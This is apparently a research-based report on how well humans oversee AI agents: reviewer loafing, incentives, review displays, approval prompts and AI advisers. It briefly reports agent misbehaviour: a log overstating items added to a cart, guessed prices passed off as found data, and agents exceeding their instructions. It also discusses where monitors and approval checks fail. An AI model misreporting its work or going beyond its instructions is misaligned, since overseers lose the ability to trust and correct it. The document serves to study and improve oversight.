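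In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues reported a similar drop in checking and a higher risk of missing failures. But Cymek and colleagues explain that people working alone in the earlier experiments checked almost everything, so a team had little room to do better. The 2016 experiment allowed a fairer comparison. Teams checked an average of 125 of the 144 diagnoses, counting each one that at least one member checked, while people working alone checked an average of 112. The difference was not statistically significant.

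If two people had each checked as often as the solo participants, and independently of each other, together they would have covered about 137. Loafing seems to have removed about half of the expected gain. The experiment was too small to show whether the remaining gain was real, so it doesn't establish that the second person added nothing.

Nothing went wrong in that experiment, so it measured checking rather than detection. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants worked alone or in pairs. Some pairs expected only their team's performance to count, while others expected individual feedback afterwards. Members of pairs who expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback performed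 about as well as people working alone, and the two together did better than one person.

Having a partner doesn't lower effort by itself, since effort fell only in the pairs where nobody would evaluate each person's work. The experiments don't show whether participants wanted to know their own score or feared a bad one, or whether feedback would still work after a year on the job.

A 25% drop would reduce the transcript reviewers' hit rate from 80% to 60%. If a flag from either reviewer counts, the results depend on the correlation r between their misses:

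| Reviewers | Hit rate of each | Caught of 20, r = 0 | Caught of 20, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, working alone | 80% | 16 | 16 |
| Two, at full effort | 80% | 19.2 | 17.6 |
| Two, with loafing | 60% | 16.8 | 14.4 |

With independent errors, the loafing pair is still slightly better than one diligent person. With correlated errors it is worse, at twice the cost.

Larger groups could do worse still. Cymek and colleagues describe an argument about nuclear security in which Sagan (2004) assumed that each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. If each extra transcript reviewer lowered everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points, two or three reviewers would catch about 17.5 of the 20 harmful transcripts, but five would catch only 13.4, again assuming independent errors. The 15% is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it shows how a company could catch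 fewer harmful transcripts by adding reviewers.

Loafing was partly sensible under the Berlin scoring, because a second check of the same diagnosis earned the team nothing. A company creates the same incentive if it records only a pair's joint verdict. Recording each reviewer's verdict and scoring it separately on planted cases would remove much of that incentive. It would also let the company estimate how often the reviewers miss the same transcripts.

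### Checking after a robot

Reviewers can also share work with a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other received boards with marks around the defects from a robot arm's inspection, which the researchers had staged. This group's job resembled AI oversight because they had to correct any mistakes in the robot's work.

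The robot marked every defect correctly in the first three blocks of 80 images, then missed five in the last block. Participants who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while those working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups seemed to try equally hard. The images were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record where participants looked. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image and spent similar amounts of time on it. The researchers suspect that those working with the robot looked without paying full attention. If so, a company that measured only how long reviewers spent on a transcript, or how far they scrolled, would not notice the problem.

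The experiment supports a less specific causal claim than the 2018 one. Participants who worked with the robot shared the task, but they also saw its marks and went through 240 images without finding a mistake by the robot. Participants working alone had defects to find throughout. Loafing, automation bias and the rarity of the robot's mistakes could each explain the difference. Loafing is plausible because Cymek and Manzey (2022) had found it when one person checked after another. A version in which some participants expected individual feedback would test for loafing more directly.

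The statistical evidence is also modest, since the difference passes the usual 5% threshold in a one-sided test but would have a p-value of about 0.07 in a two-sided test. The time measurements offer little support for fading attention. Participants working alone sped up from about 19 seconds per image to 11 over the 90-minute session, but still found defects in the last block at about their usual rate.

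### The cost of motivating careful checks

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that as an AI system improves, reviewers are more tempted to leave the work to it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that checking takes effort on every case but changes the result only when the AI has made a mistake. The rarer the mistakes, the more an organisation must pay to make careful checking worthwhile for reviewers. A rational manager might then drop the human check, or even choose a less reliable AI, although careful review of the better AI would give the best results.

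Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a formal version. The AI makes a mistake with probability p, and a person who makes effort e corrects it with probability q(e). The final result is right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

Effort can therefore raise the chance of a right result by at most p. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right results, and the person cares only about average pay and effort, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p to sustain any given level of effort.

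Suppose reading a transcript carefully takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort and catches 80% of harmful transcripts, while a glance takes no effort and catches none. Neither produces false flags. The company pays a bonus for every transcript it handles correctly. If 2% of transcripts are harmful, careful reading raises the chance of a bonus by 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6 percentage points. The bonus must then be at least $1 ÷ 0.016 = $62.50 per transcript for careful reading to be worth the effort.

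| Share of transcripts that are harmful | Bonus needed per correct result | Total bonuses per 1,000 transcripts | Total per harmful transcript caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $12,250 | about $150 |
| 2% | $62.50 | $62,250 | about $3,900 |
| 0.2% | $625 | $624,750 | about $390,000 |

The argument holds in this example, but the cost depends heavily on what the company rewards. In the middle row, only $1,000 of the $62,250 goes to the 16 harmful transcripts that the reviewer catches. The rest rewards correct results on harmless transcripts, which the reviewer would have gotten right with a glance. If the company paid $62.50 only for each confirmed catch, it would spend $1,000 and give the reviewer the same reason to read carefully. It would also have to deduct about $1.30 for each false flag so that the reviewer couldn't profit by flagging everything.

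Yin and colleagues' result doesn't rule out paying reviewers for catches, because it covers only pay that depends on whether final results are right. In much AI-assisted work, nobody can see whether a person corrected the AI or just accepted its answer, but a flag makes the correction visible. The scheme's weakness is that, at 0.2%, a reviewer's whole bonus would depend on one or two transcripts in a thousand.

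Yin and colleagues propose planting cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong, and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting them. If 50 of every 1,000 transcripts were planted, a bonus of $25 for each one caught would be enough, because the reviewer would catch 40 and earn $1,000, however rarely the AI failed by itself. Planted cases also make harm seem less rare to the reviewer, provided the reviewer can't recognise them. Random spot checks of ordinary cases don't have the same effect, because most of those cases would be right even if the reviewer made no effort. Another approach is to lower the $1. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon suggests that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will help.

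A better AI can still cause less harm overall when its review costs more. If the less reliable AI produces 20 harmful transcripts and one careful reviewer misses 4 of them, more harm gets through than if the better AI produces 2 and nobody reviews them. The company should prefer the less reliable AI only if the better one's remaining failures are much more serious, or if using the less reliable one saves enough money.

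Some evidence suggests that people make less effort when the AI is better. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 résumés for a job that required mathematical skill. Dell'Acqua randomly gave them a perfect AI adviser, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had. He could score their choices because the applications used data on people who had taken a mathematics test. Recruiters with higher-quality AI spent less time on the résumés and were less accurate than those with lower-quality AI. They were using AI advice rather than overseeing an AI system, but they similarly had to choose whether to do the work or accept the machine's answer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that people make less effort when they see a confident AI prediction.

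However, the incentive argument assumes that people work carefully only if they are rewarded for it. English mammogram readers find cancer in fewer than 1% of women, yet by Cooper and colleagues' figures, each reader detected about three-quarters of the cancers that came to light within three years. Training, feedback and concern for patients may produce much of the effort that bonuses produce in the model. The model is likely to fit better in an organisation that gives none of these to the people who review its AI systems.

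### Choice and responsibility

Reviewers may feel less responsible if their tools leave them little to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI assistant let participants choose from all six or from only four, two or one. They could also reject every action. In the last situation, all the actions led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure.

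Participants with only one selectable action felt less morally responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from each other. The single option improved decisions in the first nine situations because the assistant had removed all the wrong answers. Participants could still reject that option, but did so in only about 3% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think that doing nothing rarely seemed like a real choice, since it couldn't resolve the situation.

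The participants oversaw an autonomous system, but without real consequences, and the researchers measured how responsible people felt rather than how carefully they watched. People can feel responsible without watching carefully. In the circuit-board experiment, participants who worked with the robot said they felt responsible and had worked hard, yet they found fewer of the defects that the robot had missed. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers' own reports to detect loafing, and it is uncertain whether giving reviewers more choice would raise their hit rate.

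### The second operator in Uber's test cars

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

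About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, monitoring the vehicle's path and labelling unusual events. Uber combined the two jobs after a new tablet made labelling simpler, and the change also allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB criticised the decision because it gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a layer of safety. In its view, a second operator could have spotted the hazard and reminded the driver of her duties.

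The second operator would have had difficulty preventing the collision in the final seconds. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact and could have stopped in time only if full braking began within the next 1.9 seconds. In that time, the second operator would have had to look up from the laptop, recognise the danger and warn the driver, and the driver would have had to react. A slightly late warning might still have reduced the speed of the collision. Relieving the driver of the labelling task would probably have made no difference in those seconds, because she wasn't using the tablet, according to its records.

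A colleague could have helped more by noticing the phone earlier in the 19-minute drive. Someone in the next seat would probably have seen the operator watching a television show. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its rules, and using a phone while operating a car could cost them their job. This is an inference, since a colleague might have tolerated the phone, and one crash cannot show whether cars with two operators were safer in general. But it suggests that the second operator's presence held each operator accountable, as well as providing another person to watch for hazards.

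Uber could also hold operators accountable by reviewing recordings from a camera in each car. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. Although the company could have evaluated her at any time, her position was in practice similar to that of the Berlin participants who expected no individual feedback.

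When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and explicitly made the passenger a second monitor of the road and the system. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The passenger had no such camera, so the risk of loafing was probably greater in the passenger seat.

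## Tools that show reviewers what the system did

An alert, motivated reviewer can still miss an error because of what the screen shows. A useful display has to contain the relevant evidence, make it stand out, and give enough context for the reviewer to understand it. These are the three preconditions for monitoring in the Dagstuhl framework. They conflict because adding detail makes the evidence more likely to be on the screen but less likely to be noticed.

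### One wrong guess in four displays

Researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft asked a web-browsing agent how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes to Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they visited four times in a year. The agent often failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*).

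Suppose adult tickets cost $40, the two-year-old goes free, and passes for the family cost $420. The agent assumes that the older child's ticket costs $30. Four visits would then cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) = $440, so the passes would save $20. But if the child's ticket costs $20, four visits cost $400, and the family loses $20 by buying passes. Every step after the assumption is correct, so a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic won't find the mistake.

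A full transcript contains the guess, perhaps as one sentence at step 14 of 60. The reviewer has to find it among page loads, clicks and screenshots, and then realise that the answer depends on it.

A summary such as "found ticket and pass prices and compared them" is short enough to read carefully, but it leaves out the guess.

An alert draws attention to events its designers anticipated, such as a deleted file or a failed test. An estimated price triggers no alert, and the reviewer may take this as a sign that the work is sound.

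An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse a consequential action before the agent takes it. If the agent goes on to buy the passes, the prompt accurately shows a $420 payment to the aquarium. The agent's mistake is in its reason for buying them, which it formed dozens of steps earlier without doing anything that required permission.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, who checked an AI agent's work as its users rather than as specialist overseers. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, an interface that lists the agent's plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. One task involved finding an aquarium price for a family with a child, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts at it ended in a wrong answer. The agent estimated the child's price in six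 attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The log could also be wrong. One participant, who was ordering pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

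The second study replaced the long record with three kinds of summary, which the researchers made by hand. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps. A *citation* summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met them, and what it had assumed. Participants could still open the full record.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
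|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the difference. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the aquarium task would show the agent finding prices, comparing them and giving an answer, which would look reasonable even if the answer were wrong.

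For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record and linked each requirement to the steps that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Correct judgments rose from 35 of 48 (73%) to 37 of 48 (77%) with the new display. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

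Participants who caught an error seemed to do so faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

The green ticks beside completed requirements may explain the false confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got one. A better layout makes the agent's account quicker to read but no more accurate. To catch a false claim, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as the web page itself or a list of the files before and after the task. Participants in the third study could open a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

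Participants also wanted to see what the agent had not done, including the sources it had skipped and the information it had failed to find. An entry reading "child's ticket: price not found, $30 assumed" would expose the aquarium mistake. But the entry would appear only if the agent, or whatever software writes the list, identified the estimate as an assumption.

### Tests that could not reveal the defect

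A program can look correct and pass every test run so far but still fail on a case nobody has tried, so reviewers sometimes have to create the evidence themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who knew basic Python. Each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and had a *silent defect* in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

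In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges. The defective version ignored refunds. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero and the program would return $50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

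| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, although most of them had done some extra checking. Many asked the agent to check its own code, which works only if the agent knows where it might have gone wrong. A display could help by listing the requirements that no test has covered. In the billing task, "refunds: not tested" would have shown participants which test to run.

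The share of defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after they had seen their first-half results. They were no more likely to carry out extra checks, but more of those checks addressed the actual requirements. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and the defects varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, an alert would do little to keep reviewers attentive beyond the next case.

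### How people review when nobody prescribes a method

Experiments give everyone the same task and the same screen. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) looks at ordinary work instead. It draws on interviews, held in July and August 2025, with 17 experienced software developers who supervised coding agents as part of their jobs. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

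They did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, agreed a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because the small jobs finished quickly. They did most of their checking afterwards, which was hard because they had not written the code. Each time they asked for a correction, they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else.

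The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, and relied on a quick look through the output to reveal problems. Some simply trusted the agent when they worked with an unfamiliar programming language or library. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake for the same reasons that two human reviewers can.

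These shortcuts save a lot of time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But they would probably have missed the failures in the experiments. The plan for the aquarium task would have looked sound, because the agent guessed the price only after finding it missing, and the silent defects were designed to pass their tests. The interviews can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Practice also varied, and one developer read and approved every line.

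Other people make the opposite mistake and redo the whole job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops, each with three people who had experience of grading students' work. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, which left about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and one participant said the familiar layout of the answers had drawn them back into old grading habits.

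The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to grade each one. All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers, for example to find borderline fails, unusual answers, or cases where the AI reported low confidence. Some participants wanted to share odd answers with other reviewers.

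Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job design into 12 considerations, including variety, visible progress and some freedom over how to do the work. Nobody has tested whether the paper designs help people find more errors. Sorting by the AI's confidence has a weakness, because wrong answers given with high confidence go to the bottom of the list. Without a button for each answer, the organisation also loses its record of which answers somebody has looked at.

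### Approval prompts and attention

An approval prompt may not ensure that a person considers each risky action. The most detailed public data on how people respond to these prompts come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. When the agent presented a plan instead of a single action, users rejected 39% of the plans.

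A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading. If 98% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of them. The rejected plans are also weak evidence of careful safety checks, because people reject plans for many reasons, such as having a better idea.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see how many reviewers reject it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work in a specially built coding environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in the session and about 5% among those who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

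Anthropic used these results to argue for its own product, an automated check called *auto mode* that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no projects of their own to protect and may have cared less than real users would. Fading attention could explain the decline over the session, but so could the mix of testers, since people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts and so account for more of the later answers. Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false alarm rate. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, which is very low.

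Frequent permission prompts also lead people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

A filter can help a reviewer catch more harmful actions even if it misses some of them. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer performs like Anthropic's testers. If the agent asks about every action, the reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, which averages 5.6%, or about 0.6 of the 10. If a filter instead passes only the 50 riskiest actions to the reviewer, including 8 of the harmful ones, the reviewer catches 17% of those 8, or about 1.4.

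Asking less often therefore more than doubles the number of harmful actions the reviewer stops, even though the reviewer never sees two of them. The reviewer would stop as many as without the filter even if it passed on only a third of the harmful actions (5.6 ÷ 17). But stopping 1.4 out of 10 is still a poor result. A reviewer who caught 80% of the harmful actions the filter passed on would stop 6.4, so reducing the number of prompts helps much more if reviewers also have the time and evidence to judge the remaining ones.

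Some users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving its actions beforehand. Anthropic published data on this in February 2026. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* takes the higher rate as a sign that experienced users still watch for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* considers the increase small.

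Neither interpretation shows that experienced users catch more harm. A user may interrupt just to add a forgotten instruction. If experienced users also set longer tasks, each turn contains more actions, so interruptions per action could have fallen even as interruptions per turn rose. People also have to be watching to interrupt, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched.

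### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these problems will get worse unless developers change their approach. Its slogan is "oversight degrades the overseer". It uses the developer interview study, which Passi also co-wrote, as evidence.

The argument starts from the claim that agents need supervision while they work. Developers can't test every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and some errors don't show in the final output, as the aquarium guess illustrates. Live supervision is less necessary when the agent works on a copy of the data or when people can undo its actions.

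Mitchell and colleagues claim that supervising an agent requires sustained attention, knowledge of the task and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing, and that current products don't support any of these. These products give users long, fast-moving records organised around the agent's processing, and a stream of approval requests, while they are trying to work. The experiments with Magentic-UI and silent defects support this part of the argument well.

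The next premise is that prolonged use of automation erodes the abilities that supervision depends on. It goes back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" that operators lose practice in the skills they need when the automation fails. There is less evidence for AI agents, and much of it concerns people who used AI to write or make decisions, rather than people who oversaw agents for months. In the silent-defect study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, so knowledge of the task seems to matter. But people with more experience of AI agents did no worse than the others, and a single session with 36 people can't show whether skill fades over time.

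Finally, Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, approvals from tired users will reward work that merely looks convincing. Agents could then become harder to oversee without anyone intending it. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

The paper concludes that developers and the organisations that use agents should give overseers' needs as much weight as the agents' capabilities. It recommends showing related actions together for review, limiting what an agent may do without permission, scheduling breaks and rotations, and having people regularly do the task without AI.

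The strongest reply is that organisations should stop asking people to screen routine actions. If an automated check blocks 89% of dangerous commands and people block 14%, helping people concentrate looks like a poor use of effort. Mitchell and colleagues answer a related objection, that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They say nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that some failures are unavoidable because an agent has to serve people whose needs conflict.

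Anthropic's account of its own check supports part of their answer. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. If a user asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, only the user knows whether that includes overwriting the project's shared history. The reply is therefore convincing about screening hundreds of commands for danger, but not about asking people what they meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated checks to supplement human review, so the practical disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

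They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Participants in the silent-defect study improved in the second half, which gives that objection some support, but they had just seen which of their solutions had failed. Users in ordinary work seldom find out what they missed.

### Measuring whether a review was real

How confident reviewers say they are, how active they are in the logs, and whether the final results are right are all poor measures of whether reviewers are doing more than clicking "approve".

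In the silent-defect study, participants were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Those who missed it rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since someone who always gives high ratings is not necessarily more thorough than someone who gives low ones. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed.

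Activity is a misleading sign of success because people can do a lot of irrelevant checking. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks. Those who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing than those who didn't (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. They also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but some of that time must have gone into repairing the code. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would fix the defect.

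A correct final output mainly shows that the agent did well. In the example with 1,000 transcripts, a reviewer who approved everything unread would judge the 980 harmless ones correctly. Each of the company's two reviewers, who do read the transcripts, judges 947 correctly, so ranking by correct verdicts would favor the person who reads nothing. A bad review can also be followed by a correct output through luck. If the child's ticket had cost $30, the same unnoticed guess would have produced the right answer.

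Mitchell and colleagues list several ways to examine the review itself. Each can mislead:

| Measure | Possible sign of a weak review | Other explanations and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Reviews get shorter, or complex work takes no longer than simple work | Practice makes people faster, and a window can stay open while nobody reads |
| Share of actions rejected | Rejections become rarer as the session goes on | The agent may be making fewer mistakes |
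| Requests for evidence | The reviewer stops opening files or asking questions when the stakes rise | The display may already show enough |
| Planted errors | The reviewer approves them | Errors that are easy or look artificial make reviewers seem better than they are |
| Audits of past reviews | A more careful check finds harm that the reviewer missed | Audits are slow, and the auditor may miss the same things |

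Planted errors come closest to measuring the hit rate, but only for the kind of error planted. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were visible in the prompt, so they tested only whether people read it, not whether anyone could find a wrong assumption made many steps earlier. Reviewers may also adapt to any measure that affects their pay or job, for instance by waiting a minute before they click. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data for purposes other than improving oversight.

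Organisations can learn more from a planted error if they record where the review failed. Suppose a company plants the aquarium guess in a transcript. If the reviewer never opens step 14, the company should change the display so that assumptions stand out. If the reviewer reads the step but sees nothing wrong, training or a clearer explanation may help. If the reviewer writes "price is a guess" but approves the purchase anyway, the company should find out whether the reviewer had the time and authority to stop it.

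## AI assistants that advise reviewers

Some tools show a reviewer the evidence and also offer a verdict. The company in the example could have a second AI system read all 1,000 transcripts and label each one "safe" or "harmful". Whether the labels help depends on how often they are right and when the reviewer sees them.

The assistant can *advise first*, so its label is on the screen when the reviewer opens the transcript. It can *advise afterwards*, so the reviewer enters a verdict, sees the label and may then change the verdict. Or it can give a *separate verdict* that the reviewer never sees, and a rule combines the two verdicts, for instance by sending disagreements to another person.

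Advice given before the reviewer decides can save the most time, because it can point them straight to line 2,300 of the transcript, but the company never learns what they would have decided alone. If the advice comes after the reviewer's first verdict, the company has a record of their verdicts before and after it, and can count how many mistakes the assistant corrected and how many it caused. If the assistant and the reviewer give separate verdicts, nobody has to judge whether the advice is good, but the result depends on how well people read transcripts without help.

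### Advice or a separate verdict

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared advice with separate verdicts. It reused 10 datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on topics such as skin cancer, deepfake videos, fake hotel reviews and whether an offender would be rearrested. The people who received advice had to decide whether to trust an AI system, though nobody in the datasets was overseeing one.

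In the *hybrid confirmation tree*, the method the researchers favour, a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without AI help, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method rather than testing it in a live experiment. They took the answers that people had given without AI help, tried every possible pair of people on each case, and calculated how often the final answer would have been right. They then compared this with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

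Separate verdicts were more accurate in all 10 datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points.

Both methods give the same answer when the person and the AI agree, so the gain has to come from disagreements. Suppose people are right in a share p of cases and the AI in a share a, and their errors are independent. Let h be the share of correct advice that a mistaken person adopts, and f the share of wrong advice adopted by a person who was right. The gain in accuracy from separate verdicts is then

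(1 − p)a(p − h) − p(1 − a)(1 − f − p)

The first term covers cases in which only the AI is right. The tiebreaker finds the right answer with probability p, and an advised person accepts the AI's answer with probability h. The second term covers cases in which only the first person is right. The tiebreaker finds the right answer with probability p, and an advised person keeps their own right answer with probability 1 − f.

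The averages that Berger and colleagues report show the size of each effect:

| Disagreement | Cases per 100 | Final answer right, with advice | Final answer right, with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| AI wrong, person right | 13 | 10 | 6 |

Advised people mostly kept their first answer. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they adopted only 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of those cases. (The table combines rounded averages that the researchers estimated separately, so its gain doesn't exactly match the 4.45 points.)

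In at least two of the datasets, on deepfakes and rearrests, people answered before they saw the advice. Having already committed to an answer may be one reason they rarely changed their minds. The result is therefore stronger evidence against giving advice after people answer than against giving it before.

The tiebreakers did much worse than usual when the AI was wrong, choosing the right answer in only 47% of those disagreements. Some cases are evidently hard for both people and AI systems, so an AI's verdict isn't fully independent of human judgments even when nobody has seen it.

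The tree also has an advantage in this comparison because it uses more labour. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised person worked alone. A fairer test would give the advised arrangement the same extra labour, perhaps by having a second advised person check the doubtful cases. Real tiebreakers may also behave differently when they know a case is disputed.

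Accuracy also depends on who breaks the ties. When a weak performer judged first and a strong one broke the ties, accuracy was 17 points higher than when the weak performer received AI advice. With a weak tiebreaker, the tree was slightly less accurate than advice. The tree was also less accurate than advice with explanations in 3 of 16 comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

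For the transcript company, the tree resembles arbitration with the AI as one of the first two reviewers. If the AI were as accurate as a human reviewer and erred independently, the company would catch 17.9 of the 20 harmful transcripts, the same number as with three people, but would need about 1,100 human readings instead of 2,100.

For this role, the company has to know how often the assistant recognises harmful transcripts in particular. If the assistant labelled every transcript "safe", the tie-breaking rule would stop a harmful task only when both people flagged it, so it would catch fewer harmful tasks than one reviewer working alone.

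### One assistant for every reviewer

An AI assistant can improve each reviewer's work yet make two reviewers less reliable together. If both see the same wrong label on a transcript, both are more likely to miss the harm, even if they work in different cities and never speak.

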